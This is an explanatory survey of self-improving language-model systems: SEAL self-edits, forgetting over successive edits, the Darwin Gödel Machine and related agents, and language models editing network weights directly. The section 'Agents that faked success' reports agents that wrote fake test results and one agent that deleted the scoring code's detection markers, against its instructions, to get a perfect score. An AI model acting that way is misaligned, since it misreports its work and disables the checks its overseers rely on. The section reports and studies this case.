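*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that fine-tuning a language model on a passage hardly helps it answer questions about the passage from memory, even though it can answer them when the passage is in its prompt. Rewriting the passage before fine-tuning works better. For example, from a sentence saying that a bridge opened in 1932, a model could infer that nobody crossed it in 1930, and training on both sentences gives it more than one way to recall the date.

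In SEAL, the model does this rewriting itself. Zweiger and colleagues call the result a self-edit, and it can contain training text, training settings or both. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. An outer loop trains the model to write self-edits that score well. For passages, one round works like this:

```
for each of 50 passages:
    repeat 5 times:
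        self_edit = text the model writes from the passage
        copy      = model + low-rank edit trained on self_edit
        score     = accuracy of copy on questions, passage hidden
        discard copy
    keep the self_edit with the best score
model = model fine-tuned to write the kept self_edits
```

The last line is a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to imitate its own best attempts. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate methods but found that training with them was unstable. Each round needs fresh self-edits, because text that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one.

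The inner loop makes SEAL slow to train. Many kinds of reinforcement learning can score an answer almost instantly, but SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model to score one self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues ran each self-edit three times to reduce the effect of chance, so a round of 250 self-edits required 750 inner runs and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

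### The SQuAD and ARC experiments

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a set of encyclopedia passages with questions. After two rounds of training, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 other passages with 974 questions. In one version of the test, the model learned one passage at a time, starting afresh for each. In the other, it learned all 200 in one training run.

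| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own rewriting, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and rewriting by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own rewriting, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL training added 7.3 points in the first test and 2.8 in the second. The trained model's text also did slightly better than text from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, though the lead in the single-passage test was only about seven questions out of 974.

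The main experiment asked the model for "a list of implications" of the passage, and an appendix tests other instructions. Without any SEAL training, asking for a long list gave 49.3%, and asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. A better instruction from a person therefore helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning. The two gains partly add up, since training raised the "rewrite" result to 55.6%. Training improved the results for all five instructions, by 2.5 points for the long list and 6 to 11 points for the other four.

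In the second experiment, the self-edit was a set of choices about how to train on puzzles from ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. The model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, chose whether to create extra examples in each of four ways, for instance by rotating or resizing the grids. It also set the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which parts of the text would count towards the error.

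Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on 11 ARC puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each. Of the 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Without the reinforcement learning, 20% did, and without any fine-tuning the model solved none of the puzzles. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose its own training settings. However, the 72.5% is not a score on ARC as a whole, because Zweiger and colleagues selected puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings. The best settings designed by people solved all of them.

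Both experiments also used answers that people had prepared. SEAL can't train on a passage unless someone supplies questions about it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would let the method use almost any text, but the model would then be writing the questions used to score it.

### What the model decides

A SEAL model chooses its training data, and sometimes the learning rate and number of epochs. Gradient descent then computes every number in the low-rank edit. The model cannot specify a change to a particular weight, and its input does not include its weights, which are far too numerous to fit.

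If SEAL were applied to the email filter, it could choose which emails to label and set the learning rate, but the slopes would still determine w₁ and w₂. One advantage is that the model only has to write useful sentences, which language models do well, and needs no information about how its weights work. But a model that writes twenty sentences about a bridge can't predict what else training on them will disturb.

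In *Towards Self-Editing Models*, SEAL co-author Jyothish Pari describes a more ambitious goal, which is a model that keeps editing itself without relying only on an outside optimiser, the way a script might rewrite its own source file after each run. SEAL still relies on an outside optimiser, whereas weight-space programming does not use gradient descent.

SEAL doesn't require a model to edit itself. Zweiger and colleagues note that a teacher model could write the self-edits and a separate student model could learn from them.

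### Why the recursion stops

SEAL produces better editors. On the same rewriting task, accuracy rose from 39.7% before training to 43.7% after one round and 47.0% after two. Testing for recursion requires this comparison between successive versions of the editor.

But the improvement comes from the outer loop, which people designed and which stays the same from round to round. After a copy of the model changes its weights to learn a passage, SEAL records the copy's score and discards the copy. Only the score reaches the outer loop, so the next self-edit comes from a model that has not learned the passage. Schmidhuber's 1993 network similarly lost its changes after each sequence.

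The edits could build on each other only if the system kept the adapted copy and used it to write the next self-edit. Most edits in SEAL are about a particular passage, so there is no reason to expect them to improve the model's editing. They could easily make it worse, because fine-tuning on new material tends to damage what a network has already learned.

### Forgetting over successive edits

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It happens because different answers depend on the same weights, so a gradient step for one example also changes the weights behind other answers. The same thing happened on a small scale with the email neuron.

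Zweiger and colleagues tested whether SEAL causes a model to forget earlier passages by giving it eight in turn and keeping every edit. After each edit, they tested the model again on the earlier passages. Its accuracy on them declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL had not been trained to help the model retain what it learned from earlier passages, so the result was a baseline for later work to improve on.

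A longer test went much worse. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran 100 SQuAD passages through a version of Qwen2.5-7B and measured accuracy right after each edit and again at the end of the series. They compared SEAL with their own method, SCoL, in which the model reads a passage and lists up to ten of its 28 layers, and a low-rank edit then changes only those. The training reward is accuracy on the new passage minus a penalty for any drop on earlier ones.

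| Method | Right after each edit | After all 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, keeping every edit | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always editing the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

After 100 SEAL edits, the model failed almost every question about the passages it had been trained on, including questions it could have answered before the first edit. Even right after each edit, its accuracy was half that of the unedited model, because earlier edits had already damaged it.

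SCoL kept far more, but a simple rule that always edits the last ten layers kept nearly as much. Letting the model choose the layers helped mainly with learning the new passage, where it added almost seven points. After 100 edits, SCoL's model still answered fewer questions correctly than a model that had never been trained on the passages.

SCoL did better on long documents, which the model read in pieces before answering a question about each from memory. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), it got 42.3% right. The unedited model got 32.5% without the document and 38.0% with the whole document in view. On 20 documents of up to twice that length, SCoL got 37.0%, while editing after each piece without choosing layers got 23.0%. The samples are small, but here the edits improved the model's performance.

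SCoL also goes a step further than SEAL towards recursion. It keeps each edit, so the model's earlier choices have already changed it by the time it chooses the next set of layers. Wang and colleagues trained the starting model by rewarding both its first choices and those its later versions made. But each new round of training still begins from an improved starting model, not from the edited one. An earlier SEAL model had also written all the training text in advance, so SCoL decided only which layers to train on it.

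A different remedy is to refuse edits that cause too much forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) combines SEAL-style self-edits with a gate that applies the same limit on forgetting to every edit before it becomes part of the model. SEAL's reward, by contrast, measures only what the model gains. Losses within the limit can still add up to a large total over a long series of edits, so the size of the limit matters a great deal.

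### Searching over kinds of self-edit

People chose the form of SEAL's self-edits, and the appendix to the SEAL paper showed how much that choice matters. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model, Qwen3-8B, also write the instruction for producing self-edits. It proposed how to turn passages into training text, along with settings such as the learning rate, and then followed its own proposal. In one version, it also saw an archive of the two best and two worst instructions so far. The archive began with four instructions that people had written for SEAL.

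They trained each version for four rounds and tested it on 200 SQuAD passages:

| Who wrote the instruction | Before training | Best result | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: list implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| People: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| The model, without an archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| The model, with an archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

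With the archive, the model recovered from a very bad first instruction, which set a learning rate so high that fine-tuning ruined the copy. Similar failures in training then entered the archive as bad examples, and the next proposals avoided them. At its best, the model clearly beat only one of the two human instructions. The 45.1% also somewhat overstates the model's performance, since it is the highest of five results on the same passages.

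By the fourth round, the five instructions that the archive version proposed for training were almost identical, and their settings were exactly the same. Most combined the two human-written instructions that stayed at the top of the archive throughout the search. Cheong and colleagues suggest that such a search needs an explicit reward for novelty, because a model that trains on its own best attempts quickly stops trying anything else.

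Training also lowered the score with the best human instruction, from 50.3% to 40.7%, although in the original SEAL experiments it had risen from 49.4% to 55.6%. The set-ups differed in that Cheong and colleagues used a newer model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, kept two winners per passage instead of one, and left the original passage out of the training text. They also noticed that the rewritten passages got shorter from round to round. Short rewrites may contain fewer mistakes and so win more often, which would gradually teach the model to leave facts out. Repeated self-training can thus go wrong in a second way, with the model losing some of its skill at writing self-edits even though SEAL discards every copy that learned from them.

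*Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) shows how much it helps to be able to return to earlier versions of an edited text. The model edits the text that guides it, while its weights stay fixed. When each edit built on the previous one, a run of bad edits reduced average accuracy from 56% to below 30%, and it never recovered. A tree search kept earlier versions and could branch from any of them, so after a bad edit it returned to a better version and continued from there.

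## A coding agent that rewrites the program around a frozen model: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits ordinary code, as EURISKO did, but a trained language model writes the edits. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a simple coding agent access to its own Python program and ran 80 rounds of self-editing. The best version solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, while the original solved 20%. The model inside the agent kept the same weights, so all the improvement came from changes to the program around it.

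### How one round works

The starting agent combines Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a short program that gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other can only show or overwrite whole files.

Zhang and colleagues scored agents on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains reported problems from real Python projects, with hidden tests that check each solution. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages. For Polyglot, Claude edited the agents' code, but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises.

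Each round produces one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from its archive, which holds every working version so far.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** It draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of its attempt and the results of the hidden tests. It then describes one improvement that should help with any project.
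3. **Edit.** The parent receives this description as a programming task, with its own code as the project to change.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that score over 40% and rank in the top two attempt another 140.
5. **Keep or discard.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

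People still supply some of the ideas. Rong He (2026) points out in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that at least a quarter of the SWE-bench rounds use a goal the designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers, instead of the failed task.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

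An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the DGM is almost three times as likely to pick it. Even a childless agent that solves 20% gets 0.05. The DGM keeps weak agents available because they sometimes lead to strong ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

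### A change to the edit tool

With the original edit tool, the model had to write out an entire file to change one line. One agent in the SWE-bench run replaced this with a command called `str_replace`, which takes a piece of existing text and its replacement. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
count = number of times old_text appears in the file
if count is 0:          report that the text is missing
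if count is 2 or more:  report that the text is not unique
if count is 1:          replace old_text with new_text
```

The model now writes only the lines it wants to change, and if it misquotes the old text, the file stays as it was.

The agent with this tool scored 40.5%. Another agent, which addressed the same problem with separate modes for editing lines and short pieces of text, scored 23.3%. The edit tool may not explain the whole gap, since the higher-scoring agent had also inherited a way to view part of a file, and the two agents attempted different numbers of tasks.

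Later agents in the same line also summarised conversations that had grown too long for the model's input, wrote several solutions and chose between them by running tests, and used the results of earlier attempts when writing new ones. A human programmer could have added any of these features.

### Gains, comparisons and cost

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts:

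| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit held back everything after it. Self-editing added about 10 points over a fixed editor, but the SWE-bench figures come from single runs, so luck may explain part of the gap. Three full runs on Polyglot were fairly consistent, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

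The top scores are probably somewhat too high, because they don't come from a held-out test. On the full Polyglot set, most of which the agents had not seen, the best agent scored 30.7%, still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%. The best human-built open-source agent checked by SWE-bench's organisers scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks as the DGM's best agent.

The improved scaffold also helped other models. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Other transfers worked less well. The best Polyglot agent reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench. When either Claude model replaced o3-mini in that agent, its lead over the starting agent on Polyglot shrank to just over one percentage point.

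The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Each of the runs without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000.

### Tests in place of proofs

The DGM doesn't need the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires, so it can adopt edits like `str_replace`, whose value depends on how well a particular model uses the tool. Nobody has axioms about Claude's behaviour from which to prove that such an edit would help.

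In exchange, the DGM gives up the guarantee. A score on 60 tasks is noisy, and an agent that can solve half of such tasks will often score 6 or 7 percentage points too high or too low. The tests also cover only part of what people want from a program, so an edit could introduce a security flaw and still raise the score. Unlike a Gödel machine's proof, the score doesn't account for what a longer search might find.

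### Whether the agents became better editors

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding agent is also better at editing itself, since self-editing is a coding task. Rong He checked this against the DGM's public logs and found little support for it, because better agents did not make better edits. The average edit in the SWE-bench run gained about 1 point, and a typical edit fixed 7 of 58 tasks but broke 6 others.

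The diagnoses didn't seem to help with the failures that prompted them, either. Across 145 edits from six runs, the new agent solved the diagnosed task 12 times. If the choice of task had made no difference, the expected number would have been about 16.

Rong He then simulated the SWE-bench run with edits that had no effect on average, though some helped and others hurt. The best agent in the median simulation reached 51%, almost exactly the DGM's score. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows only that selecting the best of a varied set of edits could have produced the rise.

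Self-editing may have had a different benefit. About 51% of the DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit, so the DGM had more working agents to choose from. But the version without an archive also edited itself, and only 33% of its new agents could still edit code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's score is a poor basis for choosing parents if it doesn't reliably indicate how good the agent's edits will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the DGM's search, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

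Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent together with all its descendants. Biologists call such a group a clade, and the system is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. The measure is:

clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 20 each. A's clade score is 70/180, or 39%. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its children pass 30 and 33, so its clade score is 87/180, or 48%. The DGM would favour A as the next parent, while the HGM would favour B. The HGM also adds some randomness, so that agents with few test results can still be chosen. It tests agents one task at a time, so it doesn't have to run all 60 tests on an agent that fails the first nine.

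Clade scores predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing that descendant to keep the comparison fair. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench is smaller, with 0.51 for clade scores and 0.41 for the DGM.

Starting from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM produced an agent that solved 56.7% and the DGM one that solved 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The HGM had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231. On Polyglot it used 347 against 2,385, partly because it edits and tests many agents at once.

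In a larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM improved an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the agent had not seen, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, got 39.6% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a system given the true potential of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The HGM only estimates each clade's potential, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its choices are good.

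### Editing the improvement procedure

The DGM can't change the instructions that turn a failure into a proposed improvement. These instructions, which people wrote for coding, work poorly for anything else. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes edits into one program, which can rewrite both.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the DGM. In a second test, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The new system got 71% right, compared with 0% for the original DGM and 59% for a DGM that people had adapted to the task. The lead over the adapted version is not statistically significant. Part of the gain from 0% is trivial, because the starting agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

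A further experiment tested for recursion by giving an original and an improved editor the same task. Each started with the same simple agent, which scored 0% at grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and had 50 rounds to improve it without changing itself. In the median run, the original editor made no progress, while the improved one produced an agent that scored 62%. The improved editor had learned to track scores across rounds and keep notes on what had worked during its earlier development on paper review and robot control.

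This is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements and that the skill carried over to a new subject. But the advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the editors could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system that started from scratch reached 61% and the one with a head start reached 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the main experiments, people still fixed the model, the tasks, the scoring and the way the system chose parents. Other projects from 2026 change some of these:

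- *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator takes over only after passing a check against ground truth that no evaluator can influence.
- *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) chooses parents by having a judge compare agents in pairs.
- Dream-RSI, which *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes, improves its strategy for exploring but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

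### Agents that faked success

Some DGM agents raised their scores by faking signs of success. The problem began with the model, which in long sessions sometimes wrote fake test results instead of running the tests. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read these results and concluded that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see whether the DGM could correct this behavior in itself. They scored agents from 0 to 2 on whether they really used their tools. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, for instance by deleting made-up results from its output. Another got a perfect 2 after only two edits by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect faked results, which left the problem unsolved and went against its instructions to leave the markers alone.

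The archive records every code change, so the researchers caught this by reading the edit behind the perfect score. They had hidden the scoring code from the agents because gaming was more common when agents could see it, but the evidence the scoring code relied on still passed through code that the agents could edit. EURISKO's rule H59 had gained its high score through a similar weakness. In the main coding runs, Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the hidden tests.

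### The part that never changed

The DGM shows that a neural network can edit ordinary programs well. Lenat spent years dividing EURISKO's rules into slots before its edits worked, whereas Claude could edit normal Python from the start. But the DGM never edited the network itself, which supplies most of the agent's ability.

Changing the model can matter as much as many rounds of editing. The same evolved scaffold solved far more SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with o3-mini. Wang and colleagues took their starting agent from the DGM's code but used newer models. Before making any edits, it solved 40% of their SWE-bench tasks, whereas the DGM's starting agent had solved 20%.

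A self-editing scaffold can make better use of what its model knows, but it can store new knowledge only in its notes and instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and update the model too. They left this out because training a model takes a lot of computing power.

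## A language model that reads and edits another network's weights

In weight-space programming, a language model sets a network's weights directly, without the gradient descent that SEAL relied on. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT presented the idea on 2 November 2026 in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, repair and write much smaller networks. In the best-known experiment, Astra changed 131,072 weights of a small language model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

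Researchers already had algorithms for editing networks directly. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) cites one from 2022 that finds where a language model stores a fact and computes a low-rank edit to change it. According to *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the new step is to replace the algorithm with a language model that decides what to inspect and what to write.

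### Eight experiments

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, summarise the MIT results:

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | Weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Weights as text | 3 of 3, though Astra drew outlines and the real shapes are filled |
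| Name the training language and find the copying heads of three small language models | Middle layers only, Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right in all three models |
| Tell which of two language models agrees with whatever the user suggests | Weights, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4 attempts from weights, 3 of 3 pairs with attention patterns |
| Repair a controller whose car stalls at a ramp | One reply, no tools | Success in all 1,024 test episodes, up from none, with 3.5% of weights changed |
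| Write networks for three simple video games | Rules and source code, one reply | Breakout: 517 points against 25 for a trained network. Asterix: 53 against 55. Seaquest: 53 against 89 |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | Python, up to 50 practice batches | Won 70–79% of games against a trained network of the same size, but 26–43% with no practice |
| Improve a small language model at mathematics | Python, up to 50 practice batches | 7.9% to 48.1% |

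Copying heads are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came next.

Maier points out that some of these results are much better supported than others. The scores of the repaired and written networks come from hundreds or thousands of trials, while some of the reading results rest on three or four correct answers. Astra also had only one try at each written network and at each practice budget, so the post doesn't show how much a second try would differ. To its credit, the MIT group released all the prompts, replies and code, as well as the edited language model so that others could test it.

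### The looping fault and the edit that fixed it

The language model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 0.8 billion weights and can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often gets stuck, writing "Wait", reconsidering, and repeating the same passage until it reaches the token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. When Kundu reran the unedited model, every answer it finished was correct, so its score was low mostly because it rarely finished.

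Astra worked in a Python session that held the model's weights, without access to gradients. To see how the model behaved, Astra had to use one of its 50 practice batches, which averaged 64 problems from separate training sets. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

For every token, Qwen carries a list of 1,024 numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to the list. Much of what a layer adds comes from a block of 3,584 neurons. Each neuron has its own column of 1,024 weights in the block's output matrix, W, and adds that column to the list in proportion to how active it is. A direction is a fixed pattern of 1,024 numbers, u, scaled to length 1. Astra traced the loops to one direction that neurons in layers 15 and 19 were adding. It picked 64 neurons in each of these two layers and changed their columns, a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072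 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

The formula for subtracting a direction from a matrix is:

W' = W − c × u uᵀW

Here uᵀW measures how much of each column lies along u, and c sets how much of that to take away. The arithmetic is easier to see with columns of two numbers. Take u = (0.6, 0.8) and the column (2, 1):

1. The amount along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
2. The part of the column along u is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
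3. With c = 1, subtracting that part leaves (0.8, −0.6). The amount along u is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the neuron no longer adds anything in that direction.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published model with the original and found that Astra had gone further than this, with c = 6. In the example, the column becomes (2, 1) − 6 × (1.2, 1.6) = (−5.2, −8.6), and the amount along u goes from 2 to −10. The edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. Syed also found that these neurons wrote roughly 40–56% more along u in looping answers than in finished ones, so the direction is associated with looping.

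In LoRA's terms, this is a rank-1 edit to each matrix, where B is the column −6u and A is the row uᵀW.

The result depended heavily on the practice budget:

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) | MATH-500 answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited with 10 batches | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
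| Edited with 25 batches | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited with 50 batches | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The MIT group also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. It scored 6.8% on MATH-500 before editing and at most 7.7% afterwards, at any budget. According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the group's explanation is that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause to edit. On Qwen, then, Astra removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had, and the null result on Gemma suggests it couldn't add a missing one.

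### A different edit with the same effect

Kundu repeated the Qwen experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and wrote the grading rules before the first run. Claude got batches of 64 practice problems and averages of Qwen's internal activity. The MIT post doesn't mention giving Astra those averages, so Claude's task may have been easier.

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers cut off |
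|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Edited with 10 batches | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| Edited with 25 batches | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% |
| Edited with 50 batches | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Only the temperature part of the 50-batch edit | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% |

Claude noticed the loops in its first practice batch every time, but it left layers 15 and 19 alone. It edited the output end of the network, where the model gives each possible next token a score. The 50-batch edit changed only 6,144 weights:

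- It multiplied every token's score by 0.68.
- It multiplied the weights for four variants of "Wait" by a further 0.7, which made the word less likely.
- It multiplied the weights for the marker that ends the reasoning by 1.25, which made stopping more likely.

The first of these changes has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that any user can change without editing the weights. A language model divides its scores by the temperature before it picks a token at random, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose "Wait" scores 2 points more than the next-best token. At the experiment's temperature of 0.6, the odds of picking "Wait" over that token are e^(2/0.6), or about 28 to 1. The edit reduces the gap to 1.36 points and the odds to about 10 to 1, the same odds the unedited model would give at a temperature of 0.88.

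Kundu therefore tested this part of each edit alone. It accounted for 28–35% of the gain on MATH-500, about half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The edits to "Wait" and the end marker added another 29 to 37 points on MATH-500, so the repair did more than change the temperature. Like Astra, Claude found nothing that helped Gemma. Gemma's score fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

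Claude considered removing an internal direction, as Astra did, but decided against it because the looping and finished answers also differed in how hard their problems were. The two editors fixed the same fault in unrelated places, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor has found the cause. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly warns that an editor may have found a useful change by search without understanding the network.

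### What gradient descent finds in a few minutes

The MIT post did not compare Astra with ordinary training, so it left open whether the repair needed such an advanced editor. Syed supplied the comparison. Qwen first answered practice problems with its reasoning mode off, and Syed kept the correct answers as training examples. Gradient descent then adjusted only the weights with the largest slopes and left the rest alone. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, the results on MATH-500 were:

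| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| 140 weights with the largest slopes | 39.0% |
| 1,398 weights with the largest slopes | 42.9% |
| 1,398 weights chosen at random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 weights with the largest slopes | 45.5% |
| 139,750 weights chosen at random | 43.4% |
| Astra's edit | 18.9% |
| None, with the reasoning mode off | 41.0% |

Training took between two and nine minutes on one graphics processor, and 50 examples were enough. Gradient descent could stop most of the looping by changing only 139,750 randomly chosen weights, roughly the number that Astra changed, wherever they were in the model. Astra's edit to 0.016% of the model is therefore not especially small for this fault. The last row weakens the case for all the edits, since anyone can get 41.0% by switching the reasoning mode off.

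Most of the 140 weights act on channels inside the network whose values hardly change from one token to the next, so changing these weights adds nearly the same amount at every token. Syed tested this on a related edit to four such channels by replacing the edit with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the vectors, 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% with neither.

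Astra's edit does better when the model is allowed longer answers. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it scored 52.1% in Syed's tests, compared with 45.7% for the best full-strength gradient edit. Half of the answers with Astra's edit ran to 23,000 tokens or more, and the gradient edits scored higher at limits of 16,000 and below. Syed then added the larger gradient edit to Astra's at half strength and got 62.2%, with about half as many tokens per answer as Astra's edit alone. Syed picked the best of three strengths on MATH-500 itself, so this is not a held-out result, but that choice can't explain a 10-point lead over Astra's edit. The lead suggests that Astra had found something that gradient descent on short answers missed.

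### Repeated searches and a larger model

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 16 times across two Qwen models and seven kinds of test. They did not allow edits to the output layer or the final scaling step, which ruled out Claude's method. Three searches for a mathematics edit to the small model found edits that raised its MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The first edit changed 1,023 weights and the second more than a million, so the number of changed weights was a poor guide to the gain.

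Edits to the larger model, which has 9 billion weights, helped much less. It already scored 97.7% on MATH-500, which left almost no room for improvement. One edit raised its score on practice problems from 54.7% to 84.4% but lowered its held-out score by 0.35 points. On a scientific coding test, an edit to the small model raised the practice score from 11% to 50%, but the held-out score stayed at zero. Astra was often rightly cautious about such gains, and in six of the 16 runs it kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement.

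*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) gives better evidence that an editor can do more than stop loops. Skianis and Likas asked four advanced models to write a skill that a weaker model picks up from examples in its prompt into that model's weights. In most runs, the editors measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's internal state and wrote that shift into its weights. The weaker model could then do the task without examples. Across six tasks, the results matched fine-tuning on the same examples, except that one editor did worse. Accuracy also fell when the wording of the prompt changed. The editors made permanent an ability that the weaker model already had when it saw examples.

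*WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for such editors, found that they could write working control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to patch or compress a large language model without seriously damaging its other abilities.

### Programs in the form of weights

For *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute checking how Astra writes and reads networks. Astra wrote three new networks to play Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. The networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game that exist nowhere else, with an average of 515, so it was not copying a network it had seen in training.

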